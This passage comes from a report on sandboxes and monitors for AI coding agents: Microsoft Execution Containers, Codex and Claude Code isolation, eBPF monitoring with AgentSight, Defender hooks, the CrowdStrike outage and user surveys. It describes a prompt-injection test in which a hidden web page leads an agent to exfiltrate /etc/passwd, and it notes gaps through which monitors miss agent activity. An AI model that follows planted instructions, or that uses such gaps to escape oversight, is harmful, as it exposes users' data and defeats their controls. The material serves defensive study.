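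The policy is a short file in JSON, a common text format for settings. It lists which folders the command may read, which it may change and which it may not touch. It also controls access to the network and the user interface, including whether the command may read the clipboard or open windows. Varlock, a tool for managing passwords and keys, gives an example of about a dozen lines that starts Claude Code, lets it write to one project folder and sends its traffic through a proxy. This gives Claude Code the sandbox it otherwise lacks on native Windows, and confines the whole agent instead of only its shell commands.

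Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes an agent that updates a website. The agent needs to change the site's source code and may need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs. If it edits that configuration because that seems the quickest way to finish, it could break the live site. A policy that makes the configuration read-only prevents this, even if the agent tries to edit it. Code confined by Microsoft Execution Containers can't change the policy, so it can't give itself more access.

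### Process isolation

The default backend for Microsoft Execution Containers on Windows is the process container, which runs a command under the user's own account but with much less access than the user has. It builds on AppContainer, the Windows sandbox that OpenAI rejected because nobody can list in advance every program a coding agent will need.

Microsoft's sample code writes the list when the command runs. It uses the agent program's environment variables to find the user's development tools, and adds those folders to the policy as read-only. MXC later gained an audit mode, which records what a tool accesses and turns the record into a policy. Audit mode switches the sandbox off while it records, so it is suitable only for tools the developer already trusts. The resulting policy can still omit a file the agent needs later, but the developer can correct it without rebuilding the product.

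AppContainer also helps with the problem that forced OpenAI to create separate accounts, because Windows Firewall can recognize the identifier that Windows gives each AppContainer, unlike the synthetic identifier in OpenAI's prototype. Blocking all traffic may not require a firewall rule, since an AppContainer starts with almost no access and, according to Holmwood, MXC can leave out the capability that lets it use the internet. In the code Holmwood read, rules for particular hosts go through Windows Firewall, so they would probably need an administrator. In June, Microsoft still listed both kinds of network rule as unsupported on Windows, and Varlock's guide warns that host lists had no effect there.

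Holmwood found three ways in which the process container could enforce the rules on files:

- On systems with a new Windows function, CreateProcessInSandbox, MXC hands over the whole policy and Windows builds the sandbox.
- A Windows component called the Brokered File System can check each file the command opens. Microsoft's standard build left this method out.
- MXC can add permission entries to the user's real files and folders, then remove them when the command ends.

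The last method resembles OpenAI's approach and has some of the same drawbacks. MXC records each entry so that it can delete any that remain after a crash, which should prevent the leftover entries that Codex users complained about. But the method can still require administrator rights. Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, keeps it off by default because it changes the host's permissions. Crabbox's instructions for using it include first running Microsoft's preparation program with administrator rights.

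Users may need that method even when their version of Windows includes the new function. Crabbox's documentation reports that MXC 0.6.1, a preview version, detected the function on standard Windows 11 images in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but commands then failed because Microsoft had left the feature switched off. Crabbox therefore starts a harmless test sandbox instead of relying on MXC's own check. An IT department would do well to run a similar test before telling staff that they don't need an administrator.

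### Session isolation under a separate account

Microsoft designed session isolation for agents that need to run many programs for a long time or need their own desktop. It runs the agent under a different Windows account. Codex's elevated setup also uses separate accounts, but an administrator has to approve the program that creates them. With session isolation, the agent's program calls a Windows component to create the account.

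The component creates an agent user, shares the requested folders with it, starts a session and runs the command. When the work is over, it ends the session and deletes the account. The agent user can't open the profile folder, registry settings or encrypted secrets of the person who started it, because Windows keeps those private to each account. If Maya wants the agent to work on her shop project, MXC has to share that folder explicitly. This exposes much less than Codex's elevated setup.

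Separate accounts also make investigations easier. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Windows attributes everything in the session to the agent's identity, so an administrator can tell whether Maya or her agent deleted a file.

In June, MXC's folder sharing had a serious weakness. Windows applied a grant to everything beneath the shared folder, so sharing C:\ would have opened nearly the whole disk. MXC's developers added a filter that drops requests for drive roots, the Windows folder and a few other top-level folders. They described it in the code as an emergency measure and wrote that the proper fix belonged in Windows. A link to one of those folders could get past the filter, but the program requesting access would have to use the link deliberately.

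The Windows component determines how much the agent user can do elsewhere on the computer, and Microsoft had not released that component when Holmwood examined the code. An ordinary account can usually read many shared folders, but a more restricted one might not be able to.

### What the Windows backends require

MXC's other Windows backends use virtual machines, and all were experimental in June. The table lists Microsoft's requirements from that month and the steps to turn on the Windows features involved.

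| Backend | What separates the code from the user's programs | What Windows needs | When an administrator has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | AppContainer or the newer Windows sandbox function | Windows 11 version 24H2 (build 26100) or later | To prepare the computer if MXC has to change file permissions |
| Isolation session | A separate Windows account | Preview build 26300.8553 or later | To enroll the computer in Microsoft's preview program |
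| Windows Sandbox | A full Windows virtual machine | The Windows Sandbox feature, which Windows Home lacks | To turn the feature on |
| WSL containers | Linux containers in a virtual machine | Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 with container support | To install the subsystem if it is missing |
| NanVix and Hyperlight | Very small virtual machines | Windows Hypervisor Platform | To turn the feature on |

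Only the process container is likely to work for a standard user on an ordinary Windows 11 computer without preparation. On Linux, MXC's default backend has the same requirements as bubblewrap, including permission to create user namespaces.

A virtual machine may still contain changes left by earlier commands. In the June code, MXC reused the Windows Sandbox virtual machine for successive commands, so one could affect the next. Hyperlight avoids this by restoring a saved starting state before each run.

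### From early preview to stable release

MXC was still being tested when Microsoft published it in June. Its repository carried a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and some of the policies it generated were too permissive.

Microsoft removed the warning on October 6 and released the first stable version the next day, according to dsebastien's *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* notes. A patch followed on October 17. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) also reports the general release on Windows 11. Microsoft now promises that updates within version 1 won't break programs that use MXC. This makes MXC easier for agent makers to adopt but doesn't strengthen the sandbox.

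Some of the June gaps had closed by October. On Windows, MXC could now enforce a rule denying access to a folder. On Linux and macOS, a program could no longer reach the network by ignoring the proxy.

MXC's macOS backend also can't filter traffic by host, address or port, and its small virtual machines are still experimental. Dsebastien found that no backend changed when Microsoft removed the warning, and still recommends MXC as protection against accidents but not against a determined attacker, which seems right for now. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, similarly describes the MXC sandbox in its Copilot agent as lighter isolation without a virtual machine.

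Programmers on the forum Hacker News worried about the amount of code in the release. One counted about 350,000 lines, though another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Anderson's panel had made a similar complaint about GCOS III. The comparison is a little unfair to MXC, because most of its code only prepares a request and Windows enforces the result. But a mistake in preparing the request can still remove a protection. In June, if a developer gave MXC on macOS a list of permitted hosts, it let the command connect to any host. It now rejects such a list, so the developer at least learns that the restriction won't be applied.

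### Codex without the elevated setup

OpenAI was one of Microsoft's partners when Microsoft announced MXC, and Wiesen gave a statement of support. Sina's October report on the release, *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), named Codex along with GitHub Copilot, the OpenClaw agent and NVIDIA's OpenShell. Dsebastien could not confirm from MXC's repository or documentation that Codex used it.

According to Navigara, OpenAI connected MXC to Codex's command execution on September 13, and four days later let users select it by setting `windows.sandbox` to "mxc". Codex then reports the sandbox as ready and skips the prompts for its older setup. Because MXC needs neither the two sandbox accounts nor the firewall rule, a standard user with a suitable version of Windows can use it without an administrator's help.

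If users instead turn on the preference for MXC, Codex uses MXC when Windows supports it and the network settings allow it. Otherwise, Codex keeps their previous sandbox. The preference is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what their computer supports.

The MXC mode lacks some protections. Unlike Codex's older sandboxes, it doesn't run commands on a private desktop by default. It also can't stop a command from connecting to other programs on the same computer. OpenAI found that MXC allows these local connections in both directions, so it changed Codex to permit them by default when Codex manages the network through its proxy. If Maya keeps a test database with no password on her laptop, a manipulated command might be able to read it. The proxy's rules about outside websites still apply.

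Whether MXC is better than the elevated sandbox therefore depends partly on what else runs on the computer. For people who can't get an administrator's approval, MXC looks clearly better than the unelevated sandbox, whose network limit is only advisory.

GitHub Copilot is a simpler case because its local sandbox is built on MXC on all three systems. When a user types `/sandbox enable` during a session, the shell commands that Copilot starts run with restricted access to files and the network (GitHub, 2026). The sandbox left preview on October 7. The user still has to turn it on, and an employer may not want to rely on that.

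### Requiring MXC through Intune

Employers who manage their computers with Intune already have authority over them, so they can impose a setting without a prompt on each computer. Microsoft's plan combines Intune with Agent 365, its product for managing agents, and Entra, its identity service. An administrator would choose an agent, require it to run in MXC and set limits such as which folders it may open. Intune would deliver the policy to employees' computers, where Windows would apply it.

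In June, Microsoft wrote as if organizations could already use Intune to require MXC, but the October announcement was more cautious. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Intune policies for process containers would come "soon", and Microsoft gave the same timing for managing local agents through Agent 365. Organizations that wanted to require MXC at the October launch therefore had to rely on the agent's own settings or build their own enforcement.

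The planned policies cover agents that have adopted MXC. An employee might still download one that hasn't, and it would run with all of that employee's access unless the organization also blocked it.

### Virtual machines that an ordinary user can start

A virtual machine has a stronger boundary than a process container, and it doesn't require a privileged service like Claude Cowork's. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines, can be installed on Windows for a single user. Docker says this installation puts the program in the user's folder and needs no administrator rights.

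But the virtual machine won't start until someone turns on Windows Hypervisor Platform, an optional feature that lets ordinary programs create virtual machines. Docker's instructions for turning it on begin with opening PowerShell as an administrator. Daniel could therefore install Docker Sandboxes by himself and only then discover that he can't run an agent on his laptop, as standard users of the Codex app did.

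Once the feature is on, though, Docker's approach has an advantage over Cowork's. Docker's background program runs in Daniel's session, so a flaw in it would normally give an attacker only his rights, whereas a flaw in Cowork's service gave a route to SYSTEM. Docker's product needs an administrator only once and keeps no administrator rights afterward.

On Ubuntu, Docker's instructions use sudo to install the package and to add the user to the *kvm* group. Members of this group may use KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Membership doesn't make Maya root, but it lasts until someone removes it and applies to every program she runs, including an agent outside its sandbox. Any of these programs could try to exploit flaws in KVM. An administrator who worries about user namespaces on a shared computer might also worry about this permission, though it exposes far less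 of the kernel.

macOS has the fewest obstacles. Apple's Virtualization framework lets an ordinary program start a Linux or macOS virtual machine under the user's own account. The developer has to sign the program with an *entitlement*, a declaration that it uses virtualization, but the user doesn't have to approve anything as an administrator. Docker accordingly lists only a recent enough version of macOS and an Apple processor as requirements. Its installation instructions use Homebrew, however, and Homebrew's standard installer needs an administrator account. A developer who already has Homebrew won't notice this, but a new employee with a standard account will.

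Docker's virtual machines can face the same obstacles as Cowork's. Virtualization may be off in firmware that an employer has locked with a password, and a virtual desktop may not allow another virtual machine to run inside it. Docker also offers sandboxes that avoid both problems, but they run the agent on Docker's servers instead of the user's computer.

Very small virtual machines could make the stronger boundary more practical for everyday commands. MXC's NanVix backend starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory, according to its documentation. That startup time is short enough for a single command, but NanVix copies the working files in and out instead of using them in place, which may take much longer for a large project. It still needs the optional Windows feature.

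### Dependence on the system's maker

An agent maker that relies on these controls has to write and defend less code that needs elevated privileges, but it can't repair the controls by itself. If Seatbelt has a flaw, OpenAI and everyone else who uses it have to wait for Apple to fix it. However, one update from Apple or Microsoft can protect every agent on the computer, including those whose makers no longer maintain them.

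Apple could also withdraw the sandbox-exec command that agents use. It deprecated the command years ago, which means that developers should stop relying on it, and directs them to App Sandbox instead. App Sandbox suits apps whose permissions the developer can declare in advance, so it has the same problem with coding agents as AppContainer. sandbox-exec still works, and removing it would break a lot of software, but Apple has not promised to keep it.

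Microsoft, by contrast, is turning an experimental function into a supported one, but it decides when each computer receives the working version. OpenAI's own Windows sandboxes run on recent versions of Windows 10, with best-effort support only, while MXC's process container needs Windows 11 version 24H2. The IT department usually decides when to install that version on a managed laptop, so Maya may still need an administrator's help to get the sandbox, even though it runs without administrator rights.

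## Monitors and network filters that watch the whole machine

A sandbox built into the operating system can often work without administrator rights because it limits only the commands that the agent's own program starts. A monitor usually needs those rights because it has to see processes it did not start, some of which may run under other accounts. For example, Maya's employer may want to know what every agent on her laptop does, including one she downloaded yesterday that wasn't designed to work with the employer's monitor.

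A monitor also has to keep running when another program, such as an unconfined agent in Maya's account, tries to stop it. Most monitors therefore hold standing privilege, which creates the kind of risk that the flaw in Cowork's service exposed. How much damage a monitor could do depends on the rights it holds, which differ between Linux, macOS and Windows.

### eBPF programs on Linux

eBPF is a Linux feature for loading small programs into the running kernel and attaching them to events, such as a process starting or a file opening. Before the kernel accepts a program, it checks that the program will finish and will use memory safely. An eBPF monitor is therefore much less likely to crash the computer than ordinary kernel code.

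Linux divides root's powers into *capabilities*, which an administrator can grant separately. Since version 5.8, a monitor has generally needed CAP_BPF to load eBPF programs and CAP_PERFMON to attach them to events and read the kernel's memory. Filtering network traffic usually takes a third capability, CAP_NET_ADMIN, which also lets the holder change the computer's network settings and firewall. On older kernels the monitor needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is close to full root access, and many monitors run as root.

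Even the first two capabilities would let their holder watch programs in every account and copy passwords or private messages from memory. With full root access, an eBPF program can also change data that other programs read. Security researchers have used this to build demonstration rootkits, which hide an intruder's files and processes. The kernel's checks prevent crashes but don't distinguish monitors from spyware.

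### AgentSight

A monitor for agents has to connect what the model decided with what the computer then did. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that existing tools record only one or the other. A tool that logs prompts can't follow what happens after the agent runs a shell command, while a general system monitor records the command but not the reason for it. If an agent writes a script, the system monitor's record doesn't show whether the instruction came from the user or from a malicious web page.

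AgentSight uses eBPF to record both an agent's exchanges with its model and its actions on the machine. One set of probes attaches to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that programs call to send and receive encrypted data. These probes copy the agent's prompts before encryption and the model's replies after decryption. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections.

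A background program then links the two streams. It traces each process back to the agent through the processes that started it, and looks for actions that come soon after a reply from the model. It also checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply appears in a later action. It then gives the linked record to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst.

AgentSight needs root access or the two capabilities for as long as it runs. Its probes on the encryption functions are the most sensitive, because anyone with the same rights could use them to read the decrypted traffic of other programs that use the library.

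In the main test, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it read /etc/passwd, a list of the computer's accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task and rated an attack as very likely.

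This result is useful, but AgentSight detected the attack without preventing it. Its record continues until the file leaves the computer, when a warning would be too late to protect a password. One attack is also not enough to establish how often AgentSight would raise false alarms, or whether an attacker could manipulate the second model with text meant for it.

In the other two tests, AgentSight looked for wasted work. In one, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight identified the loop. In the other, AgentSight followed six Claude Code agents working on one project and found that they sometimes delayed each other by locking the same files.

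Zheng and colleagues also measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, although two of the three tasks slowed by more than that. Since a model's response time varies between runs, three runs give only a rough estimate. Still, few developers would notice a delay this small, so speed is unlikely to be anyone's main objection to such a monitor.

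### Endpoint Security on macOS

Apple doesn't let monitors load their own programs into the kernel this way. Since 2019 it has offered Endpoint Security, which notifies a monitor of events on a fixed list, such as a program starting or opening a file. For some of these events, macOS waits for the monitor to allow or deny the action. The monitor runs outside the kernel, so the Mac normally keeps working if the monitor crashes.

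Apple first has to grant a monitor's developer an entitlement to use Endpoint Security. The monitor runs as root, and someone with administrator rights has to approve it in System Settings and give it Full Disk Access. On a managed Mac, the employer's device-management system can grant both approvals in advance, so the employee may never see a prompt. A network filter uses a different Apple system and needs separate approval.

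Full Disk Access covers every user's mail, messages, browsing history and backups, most of which have nothing to do with agents. A monitor that can deny actions could also stop any program from starting, including a competitor's. The entitlement gives Maya some protection she wouldn't have on Linux, because a stranger who tricks her into approving a program still can't use Endpoint Security without Apple's permission. But Apple approves the developer in advance and doesn't supervise what the monitor later collects.

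### Windows drivers and protected services

On Windows, monitors have traditionally relied on kernel drivers. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that a driver can observe the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It can also process heavy network traffic quickly, and it is hard to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights. Being hard to disable matters for agents too, because an agent running in an administrator's account may be able to gain full rights without a prompt.

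Installing a driver requires administrator rights, and Windows normally loads only drivers that Microsoft has signed. Once loaded, a driver can read or change almost anything on the computer, including other accounts' files and other security products. A flawed driver may let an ordinary program do the same. Attackers sometimes install old drivers with valid signatures to exploit their flaws.

Makers of antivirus software can also run their services as *protected processes*. Windows then prevents other programs, even those with administrator rights, from ending the service, changing its memory or loading their own code into it. The maker needs a driver that starts early and carries Microsoft's signature.

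This protects well against a manipulated agent, but it also makes a bad monitor harder to remove. An attacker who takes over the monitor from inside is protected too. Microsoft's own products can have security flaws. *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported one in Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus, that gave attackers full control of the computer.

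### Certificates for reading encrypted traffic

A network filter can usually see which host a program contacts but not what it sends, because the traffic is encrypted. To read the traffic, the filter can present a certificate in the website's name, decrypt what the program sends, inspect it and forward it to the website over a second encrypted connection.

Maya's computer would normally reject the false certificate, so her employer adds the filter's *root certificate* to the list of authorities whose website certificates the computer accepts. Microsoft's Entra service, for example, can inspect traffic to AI apps for prompt injections. According to Entra Diff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), administrators can use a certificate managed by Microsoft or supply their own.

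Whoever holds the private key to a root certificate on Maya's computer can impersonate almost any website to it, including her bank's, even though the certificate doesn't give any program administrator rights. In 2015 researchers found that Lenovo had sold laptops with Superfish, an advertising program that installed the same root certificate and private key on each of them. Anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could use it to impersonate websites to the others.

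Only an administrator can change the list for the whole computer. On Windows, Maya can add a certificate for her own account after accepting a warning, so even a standard account doesn't fully protect her from a dishonest filter. It would be safer to make only the agent's commands trust the certificate, which Sandlock allows. The filter could then read what the agent sends, but Maya's browser would still reject the certificate.

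### What Defender and Agent 365 see

Microsoft has added agent monitoring to Defender, which many companies already use. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced that Defender could find more than 20 kinds of agent on managed Windows and macOS computers, including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Microsoft says the security team can then see details such as each agent's version, user and device, whether it approves its own actions automatically, and which MCP servers it can use.

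The team can also see what an agent could reach through its user's credentials, which helps them decide which agents to worry about first. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT on one computer had access to an Amazon cloud account and, through it, to stored files and an encryption key.

Defender's *runtime protection*, which was still in preview in July 2026, looks for prompt injections while an agent works. It relies on *hooks*, which are points where an agent's program pauses and passes information to another program. According to Microsoft, Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool response. An administrator can have Defender block what it detects or only record it, and Microsoft recommends recording first to see how accurate the detections are.

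Suppose Claude Code reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send Maya's passwords to a stranger. If Defender detects the instruction in the tool's response, it can stop Claude from acting on it, whereas AgentSight could only report the theft.

But hooks run only if the agent's program calls them, and they don't show what a command does after it starts. If Claude runs a test program, Defender can check the command that starts it, but no hook reports which files the test opens. In Anderson's terms, the check doesn't happen on every attempt. Defender's ordinary antivirus functions still watch the test program, though without access to Maya's instructions to the agent.

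When an agent has no hooks, Defender can sometimes inspect the traffic between the agent and its model instead, according to a guide by Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products. It can do this for OpenClaw and the chat mode of the ChatGPT app, for example, but not for agents that accept only particular certificates or that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. These exceptions suggest that Defender reads the traffic by substituting its own certificate.

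Defender comes with Windows, so Maya doesn't need to install a new monitor. But her employer has to enroll her computer in Defender for Endpoint, the version for organizations, and Defender has to be the computer's active antivirus. A company that relies on another antivirus product may therefore be unable to use these features. Microsoft has also limited runtime protection to computers that receive test versions of Defender, and Appel recommends those versions only for a few test devices.

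Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) released to businesses in May, uses the same information to manage agents. SecurityBrief Asia reports that customers in an early-access program can see which devices run OpenClaw and use Intune to block common ways of running it. This partly covers agents that haven't adopted Microsoft Execution Containers, since employers can block them even if they can't confine them.

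### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, a monitor that the security company CrowdStrike makes for organizations, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. According to Geller, the failure caused billions of dollars in damage and affected governments, critical infrastructure and large companies.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the CrowdStrike update contained only configuration data, which told the existing Falcon driver what to look for, though Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, calls it an update to a kernel driver. Falcon had gone through Microsoft's certification tests with the data files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike could then change the driver's behavior by sending new files, without repeating those tests.

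The faulty file described attacks that misuse *named pipes*, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. CrowdStrike had defined 21 fields for such descriptions, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because the tests and the earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

On July 19 a new file required a particular value in that field. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list. In an ordinary program this error might have crashed only that program, but it happened inside the kernel, so Windows crashed.

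Releasing the file in stages would have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike had not done so. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again. CrowdStrike added the missing check, began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

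Administrators who approved Falcon in effect also approved every file that CrowdStrike would later send it. The same is true of monitors for agents. Their rules are likely to change often, because attackers can reword a prompt injection in minutes, and each change could introduce a mistake into software that already has administrator rights.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft responded by requiring security companies to release updates to small groups of computers first and watch for problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). In 2025 it also began a private test of a system that lets these companies' products run outside the kernel, as Endpoint Security does on Macs.

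Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release of this system, the Windows endpoint security platform, on November 17, 2026. A security product gives Windows a set of rules, and Windows reports or blocks activity that matches them. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows and its programs keep settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources programs use.

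A kernel driver still monitors the machine, but Microsoft now provides it. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, reverse-engineered the platform and found that the driver is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The driver handles 45 types of event and contains no detection rules. If Falcon had used this design in 2024, the mistake would probably have crashed only Falcon's own program, which Windows could have restarted.

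A bad rule could still cause trouble, for example by blocking a program that Windows needs in order to start. Microsoft has added recovery mechanisms for rules that cause problems during startup.

The platform makes monitors less likely to crash Windows but still lets them watch and block other programs. DbgMan found that Windows also checks a product's access token and whether the product runs as a protected process before letting it use the platform. So Maya couldn't use the platform to run a monitor without an administrator, and the maker of a small monitor for agents might have trouble qualifying.

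The move out of the kernel has only begun. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their first products for the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike and Microsoft plan to follow in the first quarter of 2027, though Microsoft's Defender version will be only a preview. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, so it evidently intends to keep its driver. Network traffic is also missing from Microsoft's list of what the platform covers, so products that inspect it may still need drivers.

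### Monitoring on a personal computer

Maya might expect her employer to monitor what she does on a company laptop, but she has more reason to object if the employer wants a monitor on her own laptop before she may use an agent for work. People ask agents about illnesses, debts and new jobs, so a record of her prompts could reveal more than a list of the programs she runs. Defender's hooks pass on the prompts. AgentSight also copies them, and sends the record it builds to a second model. A root certificate for the whole computer could also expose her family's traffic.

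A monitor can collect much less than its rights allow. AgentSight's kernel filter passes on only events from the agent and its descendant processes. Defender's hooks cover only supported agents, and only at three points in their work. Neither method needs to record everything in Maya's browser.

This is a good answer to the claim that monitoring an agent requires recording the whole computer. But the monitor still has the same rights, and its maker could widen the filter in an update without asking Maya again. She would have to trust the maker, or her employer, to keep the collection narrow.

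A narrow filter can also miss programs, such as those Pirch and colleagues found running under Docker instead of under the agent. If the monitor followed everything Docker starts, it would catch them, but it would also record containers Maya had started for her own purposes.

It may be better to limit where the monitor runs. If Maya's agent works in a virtual machine, her employer can install the monitor there and give it access to everything inside, while her browser and private files stay outside. Anthropic's beta feature for running a company's security software inside Cowork's virtual machine works this way. But the monitor wouldn't detect what Claude does through tools outside the virtual machine, so an employer that also needs a record of that activity would do better to give Maya a separate work laptop.

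## What the need for administrator rights does to adoption

Maya may refuse to have a monitor on her own laptop, and Daniel may be unable to approve Cowork's virtual machine on his. Nobody seems to have counted the people who go without a safety control for reasons like these. Researchers have asked agent users whether they use sandboxes and how they respond to permission prompts, but their answers are only indirect evidence about administrator rights.

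### Who uses a sandbox

Before designing the sandbox described in *SideKernel*, Dimitrios Prasakis ran an online survey to find out what discouraged people from using existing sandboxes. The 80 respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one.

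The 33 current and former users could choose several difficulties from a list:

| Difficulty | People who chose it, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting everything up from scratch, including tools and logins | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the rest of the computer | 7 |
| Initial installation or setup | 5 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
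| A mismatch between operating systems, such as a Linux-only sandbox on a Mac | 3 |
| Usual tools that don't work inside the sandbox | 2 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. But six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 (60%) had never considered it, and 11 didn't know of any good options. Nine (25.7%) thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort for what they did, and four had looked into it but thought it seemed too difficult. Seven said the sandbox built into their agent was enough, which is puzzling for people who reported never using one. Some of them may in fact have been using a sandbox, while others may only have thought so, since most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

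The sample was small, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis treats the results as an informal signal and expects that fewer than 38% of agent users in general have a sandbox. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, mostly through LinkedIn and the recruitment site Prolific, and 53% said they restricted what their agents could access. This question is broader than asking about sandboxes, because a developer can also restrict access with a line in a settings file.

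None of the survey questions and answers listed in Prasakis's appendix mentions administrator rights. Someone who couldn't approve a UAC prompt might have chosen "Initial installation / setup is too hard", but so might someone who found the instructions confusing. Respondents could also type their own answers, but Prasakis left out those that only one person gave. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the need for administrator rights kept anyone from using a sandbox. Even a direct question might have drawn few complaints, since only 22 of the 68 respondents used Windows, where the problem is worst.

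The survey suggests that most people without a sandbox never reached a request for administrator rights. Removing the request wouldn't make them look for a sandbox. Turning a sandbox on by default would reach them, but if it needs administrator rights, people who never asked for a sandbox will have to decide whether to grant them.

### How people answer a request for administrator rights

People who can approve such a request usually do. In 2008 Ben Fathi, a vice president at Microsoft, published figures from Windows Vista, the first version with UAC. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of UAC prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Microsoft worried that people were approving out of habit.

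These figures are old, and Vista showed far more prompts than Windows does now. At first, half of all Vista sessions included at least one. Microsoft says Administrator Protection, its intended replacement for UAC, uses Windows Hello, so people confirm who they are with a PIN, face or fingerprint. That takes a little more effort than clicking Yes and may make people think, but its approval rates don't seem to be public.

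Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company reported earlier. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company run a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

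The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Still, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Users also rarely see a request to set up a sandbox, so they might give it more thought than they give to frequent shell commands.

In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 56.1% of software practitioners said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. These percentages are based on the 107 of 115 respondents who answered the questions about permissions. In one of the 18 interviews that preceded the survey, a practitioner said they would be "very, very extremely careful" about an agent installing drivers or changing system settings, and would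 probably make the change themselves.

Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behavior Microsoft and Anthropic recorded. The survey question was also about giving administrator rights to the agent, whereas Codex and Cowork need them to install a safety control. But users may not see the difference, because the sandbox's setup program comes from the same company as the agent and may appear while they are trying to get the agent to work. Someone with a firm rule against giving an agent administrator rights could easily refuse the one program that would confine it. The rule is a good one, so explaining the request would be better than talking people out of the rule.

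It would probably help if setup listed the exact accounts, firewall rules and permissions it will change. When Microsoft tested new designs for the UAC prompt, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without looking closely. Neither result shows that people would make better decisions about a sandbox, but both suggest that they pay more attention when they have something concrete to check.

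General warnings look less promising. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They also found no significant association in any of 80 comparisons between developers' concerns and their use of safeguards. A survey can't establish that warnings fail, but these results give companies little reason to expect that frightening people will persuade them to approve a setup program.

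### People who cannot approve

A person with a standard account may want the control but be unable to install it. In 2008, 75% of Windows computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so most people at home could approve a prompt themselves. Companies vary more. Forrester's *Sudo Coming To Windows?* describes local administrator rights as having become the norm in many companies because installing software used to require them, though this is the consultancy's impression rather than a count. Where staff have standard accounts, Windows usually denies their requests for administrator rights automatically.

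Requiring administrator rights probably loses a vendor fairly few users at home and many more on managed devices, mostly because people on managed devices can't grant those rights themselves. The accounts from Codex and Cowork users fit this, but they come from people who had a problem and wrote about it.

Vista's prompts changed how companies wrote software. Microsoft counted 775,312 programs that triggered UAC in the first months after Vista's release. By August 2008, the count of programs and tasks had fallen to 168,149, as developers rewrote software that had never really needed administrator rights. Makers of agents are under similar pressure. Codex can already use Microsoft's execution containers instead of its elevated setup, so the need for administrator rights may be temporary for many sandboxes. That need is harder to remove for monitors that watch the whole machine.

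### What the user gets in return

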